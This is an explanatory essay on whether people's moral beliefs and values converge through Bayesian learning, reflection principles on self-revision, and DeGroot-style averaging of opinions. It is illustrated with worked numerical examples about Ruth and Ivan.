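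The third study asked 717 people about 21 moral dilemmas. If people want things to the extent that they think them right, their desires about moral questions should behave more like probabilities than their desires about non-moral questions do. Cohen and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the results with those of the earlier studies, which asked about non-moral questions. Average desires also correlated with average moral judgements, so the desire-as-belief thesis may be roughly true of most people even if Lewis showed that it can't be a requirement of rationality.

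The evidence for moral Bayesianism is suggestive but limited. No participant rated both sides of a dilemma, so the totals describe group averages, not any one person's opinions. Asking how appropriate an action is may also mix certitude with importance, because someone could give a middling answer either from doubt or from confidence that the action is only moderately good. The second study found no significant difference between moral judgements and beliefs, but its analysis of whether they were practically equivalent was inconclusive. Some philosophers who deny that moral judgements are beliefs can also explain why certitude would behave like a probability, for example by treating it as confidence in a non-moral claim about the action. Finally, the participants never received new evidence, so the studies didn't test whether people revise their moral confidence by Bayes' rule, which matters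 most for a merging theorem.

### When the evidence depends only on the facts

Suppose that moral judgements are beliefs, and that people do revise them by Bayes' rule. Let m be a moral claim and f a complete description of the relevant non-moral facts. Ordinary evidence, such as a study of job losses, depends only on the facts. Once we fix f, the data are equally likely whether m is true or false. Bayes' rule then gives

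P(m and f | data) = P(f | data) × P(m | f)

and adding up over all the possible descriptions f gives

P(m | data) = Σ P(f | data) × P(m | f)

If there are finitely many descriptions and the data eventually reveal the true one, f\*, then P(f\* | data) approaches 1 and every other term in the sum approaches zero. What remains is

P(m | data) → P(m | f\*)

The right-hand side is the person's opinion, before seeing any data, about how likely m would be if the facts were f\*. Evidence determines which of these conditional opinions applies, but it can't change any of them.

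For example, let m be the claim that it is wrong in principle for governments to set wages. Ivan is 80 per cent confident of m and Ruth 20 per cent, and both think that the number of jobs lost is irrelevant to it. Then for any finding f about job losses, P(m | f) is 0.8 for Ivan and 0.2 for Ruth, so studies of job losses would not bring them any closer to agreement about m.

Let m be the claim that a higher minimum wage would be good overall. Ruth and Ivan both think m is more likely if few jobs are lost. Ruth gives m a probability of 0.9 if few are lost and 0.4 if many are, while Ivan gives it 0.3 and 0.1. They share their original prior of 0.70 that few jobs would be lost, and they read the same two studies as before.

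| Evidence so far | Probability of few losses | Ruth's probability that a rise is good | Ivan's probability that a rise is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| One study | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Two studies | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Certainty of few losses | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Both learn something about the value of a rise and move in the same direction, but the gap between them grows from 51 to 60 percentage points.

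The Blackwell–Dubins theorem still holds. Ruth and Ivan always make identical forecasts of future studies, and if they had started with different priors about job losses, as Ruth and Karl did, their forecasts would have merged. But the theorem covers only events that the data could eventually settle. The data can't settle m, which is an unidentified hypothesis like the intentions of the person who bent the coin.

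As Bradley and List point out, people don't generally know the correct moral theory, so several moral verdicts can remain possible for them given the same facts. This is compatible with the view, held by many philosophers, that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If that view is true, someone who knew f\* and the correct moral theory could work out whether m is true. Without knowing the correct theory, Ruth and Ivan could agree that the facts settle whether m is true but disagree about whether it is.

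Philosophers call a moral disagreement *fundamental* if it would persist among rational people who were open to new evidence and knew all the relevant non-moral facts. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, many have argued that if there are such disagreements, there are no objective moral facts. The calculation doesn't support that inference, because it works the same way if m is true, in which case Ivan, in the second example, stays wrong forever.

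### Intuitions, testimony and track records

To change P(m | f), people need evidence that is more likely if m is true than if it is false, even when the ordinary facts are the same. In *Bayesian Variations*, a doctoral thesis on theories of belief, Vallinder (2018) suggests some candidates. If someone Ruth considers wise tells her that diverting the trolley is wrong, she should become more confident in theories that forbid it and less confident in utilitarianism. An unexpected pang of guilt is evidence that she did something wrong if she thinks guilt is a reliable sign of wrongdoing, but not if she thinks it just makes people obedient.

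Moral theories might also have track records. Jeremy Bentham used his utilitarianism to argue for women's equality, animal rights and the decriminalisation of homosexuality, at a time when few people agreed with him. Immanuel Kant condemned homosexuality and thought that husbands possess their wives much as they possess objects. Most people now side with Bentham on these questions, so Vallinder suggests that we could treat Bentham's views as successful predictions of his theory. He warns that the difference may reflect the two men's temperaments and that the examples could be cherry-picked. Such a track record would also do little to produce convergence, because people who reject the modern consensus won't count Bentham's views as successes.

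Intuitions are probably the most common kind of moral evidence. Nissan-Rozen notes that most people treat a strong intuition that an act is wrong as a reason to believe it is wrong. But intuitions are private. If Ruth tells Ivan about one of hers, the evidence they share is only that she reports it, and Ivan has to decide how much weight to give her report. Philosophers have proposed many reasons why intuitions might mislead us. They may reflect strong emotions, evolution in very different surroundings, or rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes fail.

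Suppose Ruth and Ivan ask ten people whether it is acceptable in principle for governments to set wages, and seven say yes. Ruth, who was 80 per cent confident that it is acceptable, thinks that 70 per cent of people would say yes if it is and 30 per cent if it isn't. The answers therefore multiply her odds by

(0.7 / 0.3)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.7)³ ≈ 30

and take her to 99 per cent. Ivan thinks that 70 per cent would say yes either way, because people approve of what they grew up with. For him the answers are no evidence at all, and he stays at 20 per cent. If they go on asking and the share stays at 70 per cent, they will both expect 70 per cent of future answers to be yes, and Ivan will still be at 20 per cent.

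The same problem arises when people doubt a study's reliability, but the usual remedy isn't available here, because Ruth can't check people's intuitions against the moral truth without already knowing what it is.

### Morality learned from a culture

Ivan's suspicion is reasonable, because people mostly learn their morality from those around them. Hanson argues in *Choose: Cultural or Bayesian Morality* that this learning doesn't look Bayesian. Children copy the adults in their own culture and often come to treat its morality as true for all times and places. When they later find out that other cultures disagree, they rarely become very uncertain.

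The order of the evidence shouldn't matter to a Bayesian, because each piece multiplies the odds by some factor and the product is the same in any order. Suppose that growing up among people who approve of something multiplies a child's odds that it is right by four. If she later learns that an equally reliable culture condemns it, her odds should fall by the same factor, back to where they began. They would end up there if she had learned the two facts in the opposite order, too. Hanson observes that in practice, what people learn first counts for much more.

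He also argues that if cultures changed their moral views by rational updating, the changes should roughly follow a random walk, which they usually don't. But although a Bayesian's estimates form a martingale given the Bayesian's own beliefs, someone who already knows the truth would expect them to drift towards it. So a long trend in moral opinion could come from people slowly learning. It is evidence of irrational updating only if they could have foreseen its direction, since they should then have changed their minds at once.

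Hanson offers people four options: limit their moral claims to their own culture, accept that they didn't form their moral beliefs as Bayesians, adopt a culturally neutral position of great uncertainty, or try to explain why they and their friends are an exception. Limiting moral claims to one culture removes the disagreement by removing the shared question, as the indexical reading of "good" did. If people weren't Bayesians, the merging theorem doesn't apply to how they formed their beliefs. The neutral position is the most promising for convergence, because people who stopped favouring the views they were raised with would start much closer together.

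A reader commented on the post that this argument proves too much. Cultures have also disagreed about science, the reader said, but learning that doesn't make a rational person unsure whether modern science is better than Aztec science. The objection is fair if we have some way to tell which moral views are better supported. In science, successful predictions help convince people who initially disagreed. The reader's moral examples were slavery and political oppression, but only someone who already condemns these would take them as evidence that a culture's morality is worse.

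### Possibilities that nobody had considered

People also change their moral views by thinking of something new. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. Vallinder points out that someone who had never heard of this case would not have assigned any probability to the claim that they must stay connected. Conditioning can't describe the change in their beliefs when they hear of it, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among possibilities that a person already has in mind. Vallinder calls this change *awareness growth*.

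He thinks it is central to the most widely used method in ethics, the search for *reflective equilibrium*. People compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles, and revise both until the principles explain the judgements. Along the way they come up with principles and cases that are new to them.

Theorists have proposed rules for awareness growth, but these are weaker than Bayes' rule. One of them, *reverse Bayesianism*, requires people to keep the ratios between their old probabilities. Suppose Ruth and Karl both give utilitarianism 60 per cent and Kant's ethics 40 per cent, and then hear about contractualism for the first time. Ruth gives it 10 per cent, which leaves 54 and 36 for the others. Karl gives it 80 per cent, which leaves 12 and 8. Both have kept the ratio of three to two, so the rule can't be used to decide which of them has judged contractualism correctly.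 Even this rule may be too strict, since a new idea can undermine one old hypothesis more than another. Vallinder concludes that two people with the same prior can become aware of the same things and end up with "radically different" probabilities.

Ruth and Karl's opinions could still merge if both give contractualism some probability and later evidence can distinguish it from its rivals. But each new idea can make their opinions diverge again, and the theorem doesn't cover people whose list of possibilities keeps growing. Vallinder leaves open whether any reasonable prior over moral claims meets the conditions for merging.

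Simulations of reflective equilibrium give another reason for doubt. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community whose members consider one case at a time. When a principle conflicts with an intuition, a member can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the principle, or become more or less strict about which cases fit it. Every member was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium eventually, but the community rarely settled on a small number of equilibria. Even members who began with the same principles and shared intuitions about the cases could diverge, because they resolved conflicts differently. The model isn't Bayesian, and the simulated members worked alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that when real communities do reach a shared equilibrium, it is partly because their members talk to one another.

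### The best case for moral convergence

The philosopher Martin Peterson is much more optimistic. In *Depolarization* (2023), a chapter of the book *Ethics in the Gray Area*, he defends the *moral convergence thesis*, according to which all rational moral peers who accept the axioms of probability will end up with the same moral opinions, held with the same confidence, whatever opinions they started with. *Moral peers* are people who have the same information and are equally likely to evaluate a moral claim correctly. Peterson acknowledges limitations to his argument and explores them in computer simulations.

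The axioms can't produce this result alone. They require only that probabilities are never negative, that certainty counts as 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims add up. Ruth and Ivan satisfy them with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The result must depend mostly on the assumption that they are peers, which might lead them to agree if they treat each person's verdict as evidence. Suppose Ruth accepts a claim and Ivan rejects it, and both think that each of them is right 80 per cent of the time. Ruth's verdict multiplies the odds by 4 and Ivan's divides them by 4, so the two cancel out. If both considered the claim 50 per cent likely before taking either verdict into account, they will now agree on 50 per cent.

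But the verdicts would also cancel out if Ruth and Ivan had started from 20 and 80 per cent, and they would stay at those figures. So to agree, even peers who trust each other equally need something close to a common prior, or a further rule about how to respond to disagreement.

People also have to recognise each other as peers. Vavova (2014) accepts that someone who disagrees with a peer should become agnostic, but denies that there is much peer disagreement about morality. If Ruth and Ivan disagreed about nearly every moral question, neither would have much reason to think the other equally likely to be right. The convergence thesis could then be true while the deepest disputes remained unresolved.

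A moral realist, who believes that there are objective moral facts, can make a different argument. Suppose people's intuitions track those facts, even weakly. If a claim is true, 60 per cent of people find it intuitive, and if it is false, only 40 per cent do. Ruth and Ivan both accept this, and start at 80 and 20 per cent. They ask 100 people, and 60 find the claim intuitive. Each intuition in favour multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each one against divides them by 1.5, so the total effect is

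1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

After hearing a hundred unreliable witnesses, Ivan moves to 99.9 per cent and Ruth to over 99.99, which almost eliminates their initial disagreement of 60 percentage points.

The calculation depends on people forming their intuitions independently. If all 100 had copied a single teacher, their answers would together count as only one intuition. A unanimous yes would then take Ivan from 20 to 27 per cent and Ruth from 80 to 86. Real people's intuitions are probably only partly independent, since people share an evolutionary history and often a culture.

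### What a realist has to add

The existence of moral facts is therefore not enough to make the Blackwell–Dubins theorem apply to moral claims. A realist also has to show that:

- People take in the same moral evidence, for example by reporting their intuitions honestly, and condition on all of it.
- They already have the competing moral views in mind, and nobody gives zero probability to a view that others take seriously.
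- Everyone expects the evidence to come out differently in the long run depending on which view is true, and they agree closely enough about what it would look like in each case.

To draw a conclusion about people's values, and not just their beliefs about value, the realist must also assume that people want what they believe to be good.

The requirement about the long run is the hardest to meet, and realism doesn't guarantee that it is met. Vavova notes that there could be objective moral facts even if nobody knew any of them. Convergence doesn't require realism either. Ruth and Ivan came to agree because they assumed that intuitions track the truth. They would have agreed just as quickly if 60 per cent of people had inherited the intuition by accident and there were no moral facts.

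## Whether one mind's values settle as it learns

Even if no shared moral truth brings Ruth and Ivan to agree, each person's own values might still settle. People revise their values many times over a lifetime, and usually approve of each revision when they make it. Ruth might come to care more about equality after a year as a union representative, and then more about liberty after a quarrel with the union. If such revisions eventually tapered off, that would be a more modest kind of convergence than agreement between them.

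### Learning what one wants

One way to model these revisions is to treat them as discoveries. *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) models people as unsure of their own utility function and learning about it from experience. *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding 2008) illustrates the idea with someone choosing fruit for lunch. She has eaten many apples but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before she buys it.

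Houlding calls the facts that determine what she would really prefer her *state of mind*, θ. If u(r | θ) is the utility of an outcome r when θ is her true state of mind, then her *adaptive utility* for r is the average

V(r) = Σ P(θ) u(r | θ)

Her true preferences stay the same throughout. Only her beliefs about them change, and they do so by Bayes' rule.

Suppose Ruth is buying lunch. An apple is worth 0.5 to her. A banana is worth 1 if she likes bananas and 0 if she doesn't, and she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she does. For a single lunch she should buy the apple, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. For two lunches, she should try the banana first. Its expected value on the first day is 0.4, and on the second day she can choose the fruit she now knows she prefers, which has an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The total is 1.1, compared with 1.0 for two apples. Cyert and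 DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, describe this kind of exploration as an investment that yields information. Houlding cites a study of three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households, in which a model of shoppers who try brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than a model of shoppers who buy whatever seems best at the time.

The average makes sense only if the utilities in different states of mind are on a common scale. If we multiplied both utilities by 10 in the state where Ruth likes bananas, she would still prefer the same fruit in that state. But the banana's average would rise to 4 and the apple's only to 2.3, so she would buy the banana even for a single lunch. Houlding therefore requires that Ruth can compare, for example, eating a banana when she likes bananas with eating an apple when she doesn't.

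### Why the estimates settle

Let U be what some outcome is really worth to Ruth, on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Let Vₙ be her estimate after n experiences, meaning her expectation of U given everything she knows by then. If we write Eₙ for her expectation at that point, then

Eₙ[Vₙ₊₁] = Eₙ[Eₙ₊₁[U]] = Eₙ[U] = Vₙ

so the estimate she expects to have next is always the one she has now. Tasting the banana, for instance, will move her estimate to 1 with a probability of 0.4 and to 0 with a probability of 0.6, which average to 0.4. Her estimates form a martingale, as the likelihood ratio did when she and Karl watched the coin.

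The gambler argument that applied there applies here too, and the mathematician Joseph Doob used it to limit how often a martingale can climb from one level to another. Suppose the gambler trades a share whose price is always Vₙ, buying when it is at or below 1/4 and selling when it next reaches 3/4 or more. Each completed climb earns at least 1/2. If the game ends while the gambler still holds a share, the loss on it is at most 1/4, because it cost no more than that and its price can't fall below zero. As the online post *Optional stopping* proves, no strategy with a finite expected duration can make an average profit from a martingale whose steps are bounded. So

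1/2 × E[number of climbs] − 1/4 ≤ 0

and the expected number of climbs is at most one half. This holds however long the game lasts, so it holds for the whole history of Ruth's estimates. For climbs from a to b, the same argument gives a limit of a / (b − a).

If her estimates never settled, they would keep falling below some fraction a and rising above some larger fraction b forever. For any given pair of fractions, the expected number of climbs from below a to above b is finite, so the probability of infinitely many is zero. Because we can list all the pairs, the probability that this happens for at least one of them is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities, which is zero. So her estimates converge with probability one.

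If there are finitely many outcomes, Ruth's estimates for all of them converge, and so does her ranking of any two gambles over them, unless the two end up exactly tied. Her estimates converge to her expectation of U given everything she will ever learn, by a theorem of Paul Lévy that QuantEcon uses to prove that opinions merge. This limit may not equal U. If Ruth buys an apple every day and never hears anything more about bananas, her estimate for bananas will stay at 0.4, whether or not she would have liked them.

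### What has to be true of each revision

The proof used U only to show that Ruth's present estimate equals the one she expects to have later. Any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that meets this condition will settle, even if there was no fact in advance about what she really wanted. This matters for convictions like Ivan's objection to governments setting wages, because reflection may partly create the answer instead of discovering it.

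Philosophers call conditions of this kind *reflection principles*. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, holds that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they might later have. He applies the same requirement to values. For example, a boy called Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, but he knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He would sell three marbles for one block now and buy them back for nine blocks next year, leaving him with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks.

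Staying within the range isn't enough for values to settle. Suppose Ruth's value for something is 0.5, and she thinks it will rise to 0.9 with a probability of 99 per cent and otherwise fall to 0.1. Her present value is within the range, but she can foresee a rise. *Desire Reflection*, a principle that Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, formulates, uses the average instead:

desire for X now = expected desire for X later

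This allows people to foresee changes in their tastes. Someone can prefer bananas today and know that they will prefer oranges tomorrow, as long as they already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. But suppose they now want coffee for breakfast in two days, and know that tomorrow they will want orange juice for that breakfast instead. They might pay 10 cents today to change their order to coffee and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back to juice. They could avoid this by not paying for the first change, but Arntzenius still finds the foreseeable reversal worrying.

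He also argues for changes that come only from evidence. Just as Bob should copy the better-informed Alice if they have the same aims, people should take the advice of a friend who started with the same beliefs and utilities as they did and has since learned more. A future self who differs only in having more evidence is like that friend.

The principle applies more safely to the value of complete outcomes than to how welcome a piece of news would be. *Desire Reflection*, a blog post replying to Arntzenius, describes a lottery in which a $1 ticket gives Mary a 50 per cent chance of winning $1,000. An administrative error also gives her a 0.01 per cent chance of winning without a ticket. At first, the news that she has bought a ticket is worth $499 to her, and the news that she hasn't is worth 10 cents. Later she finds out whether she has won but can't remember whether she bought a ticket.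 Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would be a dollar better off. She can foresee this and still be right to buy the ticket. Her utilities for money never change, but once she knows the result, having bought a ticket is no longer evidence about whether she won.

### What makes a change a learning experience

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, points out that the exact form of the reflection principle is the martingale property, and that it applies to estimates of any quantity. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves that a change of opinion could be the result of learning, even if the person can't say what they learned, if and only if their present probabilities are a weighted average of the ones they might move to.

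Suppose Ruth is 40 per cent confident that she likes bananas, and will soon be either 20 or 80 per cent confident. A weight of 2/3 on 20 and 1/3 on 80 gives an average of 40, so she could be about to learn something. If she will instead be either 60 or 80 per cent confident, no weighted average equals 40, and she can't regard the change as learning. For her estimates to be a martingale, the weights also have to match how likely she thinks each change is. If, in the first case, she is 90 per cent sure of moving to 80, she expects her confidence to rise to 74 per cent on average, so her estimates are not a martingale.

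A related test uses decisions. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a theorem that people never expect to do worse by making an informed decision than an uninformed one. If the shop gave Ruth a free taste of the banana, the expected utility of a single lunch would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. Huttegger's *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge* (2014) turns this into a requirement that genuine learning can't foreseeably lead to worse decisions. So if waiting itself has no downside for Ruth and she would still rather decide now than leave the decision to her later self, she doesn't think of what is about to happen to her as learning.

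### When to refuse to defer to a later self

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would make him want to steer towards the rocks. His present values were not an average of the ones he expected to have, so they violated reflection. In Huttegger's view, the violation correctly indicates that Ulysses didn't regard the coming change as rational. It doesn't mean that he should have started to find the rocks more attractive.

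Van Fraassen prefers to defend the principle without exceptions. If a hypnotist or a brain injury will control what someone says, he doesn't count the result as their own values, and the principle doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to death. If they will still be in control, they can commit themselves to changing their mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, and who will have this deficiency for the next five years. The scientist should expect to feel drawn to materialism and should discount the feeling. Similarly, people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains start to wait for a stronger pain when their chilblains get worse. Drink, tiredness and infatuation are harder cases, because it isn't clear how much control the person still has.

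People often don't know in advance whether an experience will teach them something or just change their minds. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a political movement deserves her career, and plans to spend a month with it. If the month is a fair test, she will end up either 90 or 10 per cent confident, with equal probability. If the movement is good at stirring up enthusiasm, she will end up 90 per cent confident whether it deserves her or not. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the month will be a fair test.

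She therefore has a 75 per cent chance of ending up at 90, and her expected confidence is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70 per cent. Since she can foresee this rise from 50, she shouldn't fully trust her later self. If she does end up at 90, there is only a 1/3 chance that the month was a fair test, so her present view is that the movement would then deserve her career with a probability of

1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.63

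If she remembers this and corrects her confidence to 63.3 per cent when she is enthusiastic, her expected confidence is 0.75 × 63.3 + 0.25 × 10 = 50 per cent, and she meets the condition again.

Forgetting also violates reflection, because someone who is certain today that they had a croissant for breakfast can expect to be unsure in a year. Huttegger accepts that allowing this can be sensible, since remembering everything has drawbacks too. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse.

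A person's true preferences can change too. Houlding calls this *evolving utility*, and thinks it explains fashions better than Cyert and DeGroot's suggestion that people are learning what they like. If what Ruth really wants keeps changing, estimates of it will never settle, even if they are perfectly accurate.

### Small steps that never settle

Ruth could approve of every revision she makes and still not meet the condition. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 represents how much she cares about equality as opposed to liberty. The number starts at 0, and her nth revision moves it by 1/n. It goes up until the next step would take it past 1, then down until the next step would take it below 0, and so on. The steps shrink, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the remaining steps are always enough to cross the range again.

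She changes direction after revisions 1, 3, 7, 18, 48, 129 and 349, and each crossing takes about 2.7 times as many revisions as the one before. By revision 349, a single revision moves her by less than 0.003. The next crossing will take about 600 revisions, which is more than 11 years if she makes one a week. A friend who watched her for a few months would probably think her values had almost settled.

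Each step can seem like an improvement to her at the time. While moving towards equality, she might mostly read people slightly more egalitarian than she is, and find them persuasive. On the way back, she might do the same with people who care slightly more about liberty. She judges each step by the values she has when she takes it. She can't be using one fixed standard, because a standard that ranked 1 above 0 on the way up would still do so on the way down.

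If Ruth notices the pattern, she violates Desire Reflection at every step, because she knows which way she will move next. This predictable direction keeps her from settling. If a fair coin decided whether each step went up or down, and there were no limits at 0 and 1, her values would be a martingale. They would converge with probability one, because the squares of the steps, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, have a finite sum of about 1.64.

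If she doesn't notice the pattern, she may sincerely believe that she is learning what matters to her. But her own history will become evidence against this. An honest estimate that is at or below 1/4 has at most a 1/3 chance of ever reaching 3/4, since otherwise its expected later value would be more than 1/4. By symmetry, the same is true of the journey back. By revision 349 Ruth has made four climbs and three returns, and the probability of this for an honest estimate is at most

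(1/3)⁷ = 1/2,187

So she should suspect that she was badly wrong about what kinds of experience to expect, or that she hasn't been learning about a fixed quantity.

### Why two settled people can still differ

Suppose Ruth and Ivan both meet the condition all their lives, so that each of them settles. Write U_R for what an outcome is really worth to Ruth, and U_I for what it is worth to Ivan. Then

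Ruth's value → E[U_R | everything she ever learns]

Ivan's value → E[U_I | everything he ever learns]

These limits can differ even if Ruth and Ivan learn exactly the same things. Suppose neither has eaten a banana, and each thinks they have a 40 per cent chance of liking bananas. Each tries one and tells the other whether they liked it. Ruth likes hers and Ivan doesn't, so her value rises from 0.4 to 1 and his falls to 0. Their values now differ even though they agree on every relevant fact, including that Ruth likes bananas and Ivan doesn't. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem could bring their beliefs about both U_R and U_I together, but each would still choose what to eat by their own utility, U_R for Ruth and U_I for Ivan.

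They can still learn from each other. If Ivan thinks he is 70 per cent likely to enjoy bananas given that Ruth does, her report that she likes them will raise his value from 0.4 to 0.7 before he tries one. But once he has tasted a banana himself, her report makes no difference.

If Ruth and Ivan were both estimating a moral truth common to everyone, there would be only one U, and they would need to find evidence about it that they both accept. Otherwise, their values will end up close together only if U_R and U_I were close to begin with. Shared biology and a similar upbringing may well make this true for many people, but learning only reveals that similarity.

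## Convergence by averaging with other people

Ruth and Ivan might also change each other's values directly. People often move towards the views of friends and colleagues they respect, without learning any new facts. If everyone keeps doing this, their views converge under fairly mild conditions. The theorems that prove this don't require evidence or priors, so they apply to values as easily as to beliefs.

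### How repeated averaging works

The standard model comes from Morris DeGroot, who also worked on adaptive utility. He proposed it in 1974 as a way for a panel of experts to agree on probabilities. Each person i has a position xᵢ and gives a weight wᵢⱼ to each person j, including themselves. No weight is negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. In every round, all of them replace their positions with a weighted average of everyone's:

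new xᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

The positions don't have to be probabilities. They could be points on the earlier scale from liberty (0) to equality (1). Ruth starts at 0.9 and Ivan at 0.3. Ruth gives her own position a weight of 0.8 and Ivan's 0.2, while Ivan gives Ruth's position 0.4 and his own 0.6. After one round they are at

Ruth: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Ivan: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54

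| Round | Ruth | Ivan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.732 | 0.636 | 0.096 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.674 | 0.038 |
| Limit | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Each round multiplies the gap by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so it shrinks toward zero. Two-thirds of Ruth's position plus one-third of Ivan's equals 0.7 at the start and stays there in every round, because Ivan gives Ruth twice as much weight as she gives him. As the gap closes, both positions must therefore approach 0.7.

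Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, give the exact condition for larger groups. When all the members give some weight to their own positions, they will reach a common position from any starting point if and only if at least one person influences everyone else, directly or through a chain of other people. Two groups that ignore each other will therefore usually settle on different positions. If one person ignores everyone but still influences them all, the whole group ends up at that person's position. If members gave no weight to their own positions, they might never agree. For example, if Ruth and Ivan each adopted the other's position completely, they would swap 0.9 and 0.3 forever.

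### Influence without evidence

When a group does converge, its final position is a weighted average of the starting positions:

final position = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The shares p₁, p₂ and so on depend only on who gives weight to whom. The psychologist John French, who described a version of the model in 1956, wanted to use it to measure *social power*, a person's ability to sway the group. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, three people stand in a line, and each gives equal weight to themselves and their immediate neighbours. The person in the middle has a share of 3/7, and the other two have 2/7 each.

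If Ruth and Ivan exchanged weights, so that she gave him 0.4 and he gave her 0.2, they would meet at 0.5 instead of 0.7. They would also meet at 0.5 with the original weights if Ruth had started at 0.6. No fact about wages, or about anything else outside the two of them, enters the calculation. By contrast, Ruth and Karl's forecasts of the bent coin approached 0.65 because the coin landed heads about 65 per cent of the time, and their forecasts would have approached a different number if the coin had a different bias.

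Averaging also can't take anyone outside the range of positions the group started with, whereas evidence can. Suppose a concert needs a healthy singer and an open hall. Ruth knows that the singer is well and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the hall is open. Karl knows that the hall is open and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the singer is well. They both give the concert 30 per cent, so averaging would leave them there. But if each trusts what the other knows, they will both become certain that the concert will go ahead. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, uses an example like this to show that learning from other people is different from averaging with them. (When Ruth and Karl exchanged probabilities under a common prior, they were learning in this way.)

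We can add evidence to the averaging model and see what changes. *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, describes a model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause in which the truth T also pulls on people with some strength τ:

new position = τT + (1 − τ) × average of other positions and one's own

Suppose τ is 0.1 for both Ruth and Ivan, and T is 0.2. They will both end up at 0.2, wherever they started and however they weight each other, because every round reduces the larger of their distances from T by at least a tenth. With τ at zero, where they end up depends only on their starting positions and the weights. Studies could provide the pull toward T for a claim about jobs, but for a question about what matters, there would have to be a moral truth and some evidence that tracked it.

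### Whether respect requires averaging

DeGroot's theorem tells us what happens if people average. The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner argued that people who respect one another are rationally committed to doing so. Lehrer and Wagner (1981), in *Consensus and Philosophical Issues*, call politics and ethics the most obvious applications of the idea of consensus. Applied to Ruth and Ivan, their argument runs roughly as follows:

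1. Ruth respects Ivan's judgement, so she should give his position some weight.
2. If she stays at 0.9, she is acting as if his position had a weight of zero.
3. After one round of averaging they still disagree. She has learned nothing that should make her respect him less, so she should average again with the same weights.
4. Continuing like this takes them both to 0.7, so to reject 0.7 is to ignore the other person at some stage.

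The lecture slides quote Lehrer's description of the only alternative as "individual dogmatism at some stage".

The second step assumes that averaging is the right way to show respect. A Bayesian can respect Ivan's judgement by treating what he says as evidence and conditioning on it, and the result needn't be an average. As Bradley points out, if Ruth thinks Ivan's estimates are badly biased, hearing one might even move her away from it. Averaging could produce that shift only by giving his estimate a negative weight. Bradley also notes that fixed weights can't reflect whether two people reached the same view independently or from the same evidence.

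The third step risks counting the same opinion twice. When Ivan reports 0.54 in the second round, he has moved only because he heard Ruth's 0.9, which she already knew. A change of mind can be informative, however. In Bradley's example, Bob knows whether Cara is reliable, and Ann sees him move towards Cara's view. This gives Ann a reason to trust Cara more, but that means changing her weights, not applying the old ones again. Bradley concludes that rationality doesn't require consensus, at least when the aim is to get the facts right.

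The political theorist Robert Goodin disputes Lehrer's proof in *Consensus Interruptus* (2001), partly because people could use it to excuse intolerance. If all reasonable and patient people of good will must eventually agree, then anyone who holds out must be unreasonable, impatient or lacking in good will.

### Deferring to someone about ends

Accuracy could justify the weights given to people's beliefs, since a forecaster who is usually right deserves more weight than one who is usually wrong. It is much less clear what would justify giving Ivan's ultimate aims a weight of 0.2.

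Bradley describes three reasons to revise your preferences when you hear someone else's. Suppose Alice gives Bob her ranking of the local restaurants. He might adopt it because he wants to take her somewhere she will enjoy. He might know that she cares only about price, and use her ranking to work out which restaurants are cheap. Or he might defer to her ranking because he thinks she has excellent taste.

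In the first two cases Bob's ends stay the same, since he already wanted to please Alice or save money. Only the third could give him a reason to change what he wants for its own sake, and it requires Alice to be a better judge of something than he is. If that something is what Bob will enjoy, he is just learning about himself. If it is what is worth wanting, Alice's ranking is evidence about a fact, and he needs some reason to think she judges it well.

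We could instead interpret the weights as how much people care about agreeing with one another, as friends choosing a restaurant often do. Averaging then can't lead them away from the right answer, because there isn't one, and it makes sense to keep averaging while they differ, because they still want to agree. This is probably the best defence of averaging for values, but it works only for people who want to agree more than they want to keep their present aims. Ivan might be very fond of Ruth and still not want to compromise with her on whether governments should set wages.

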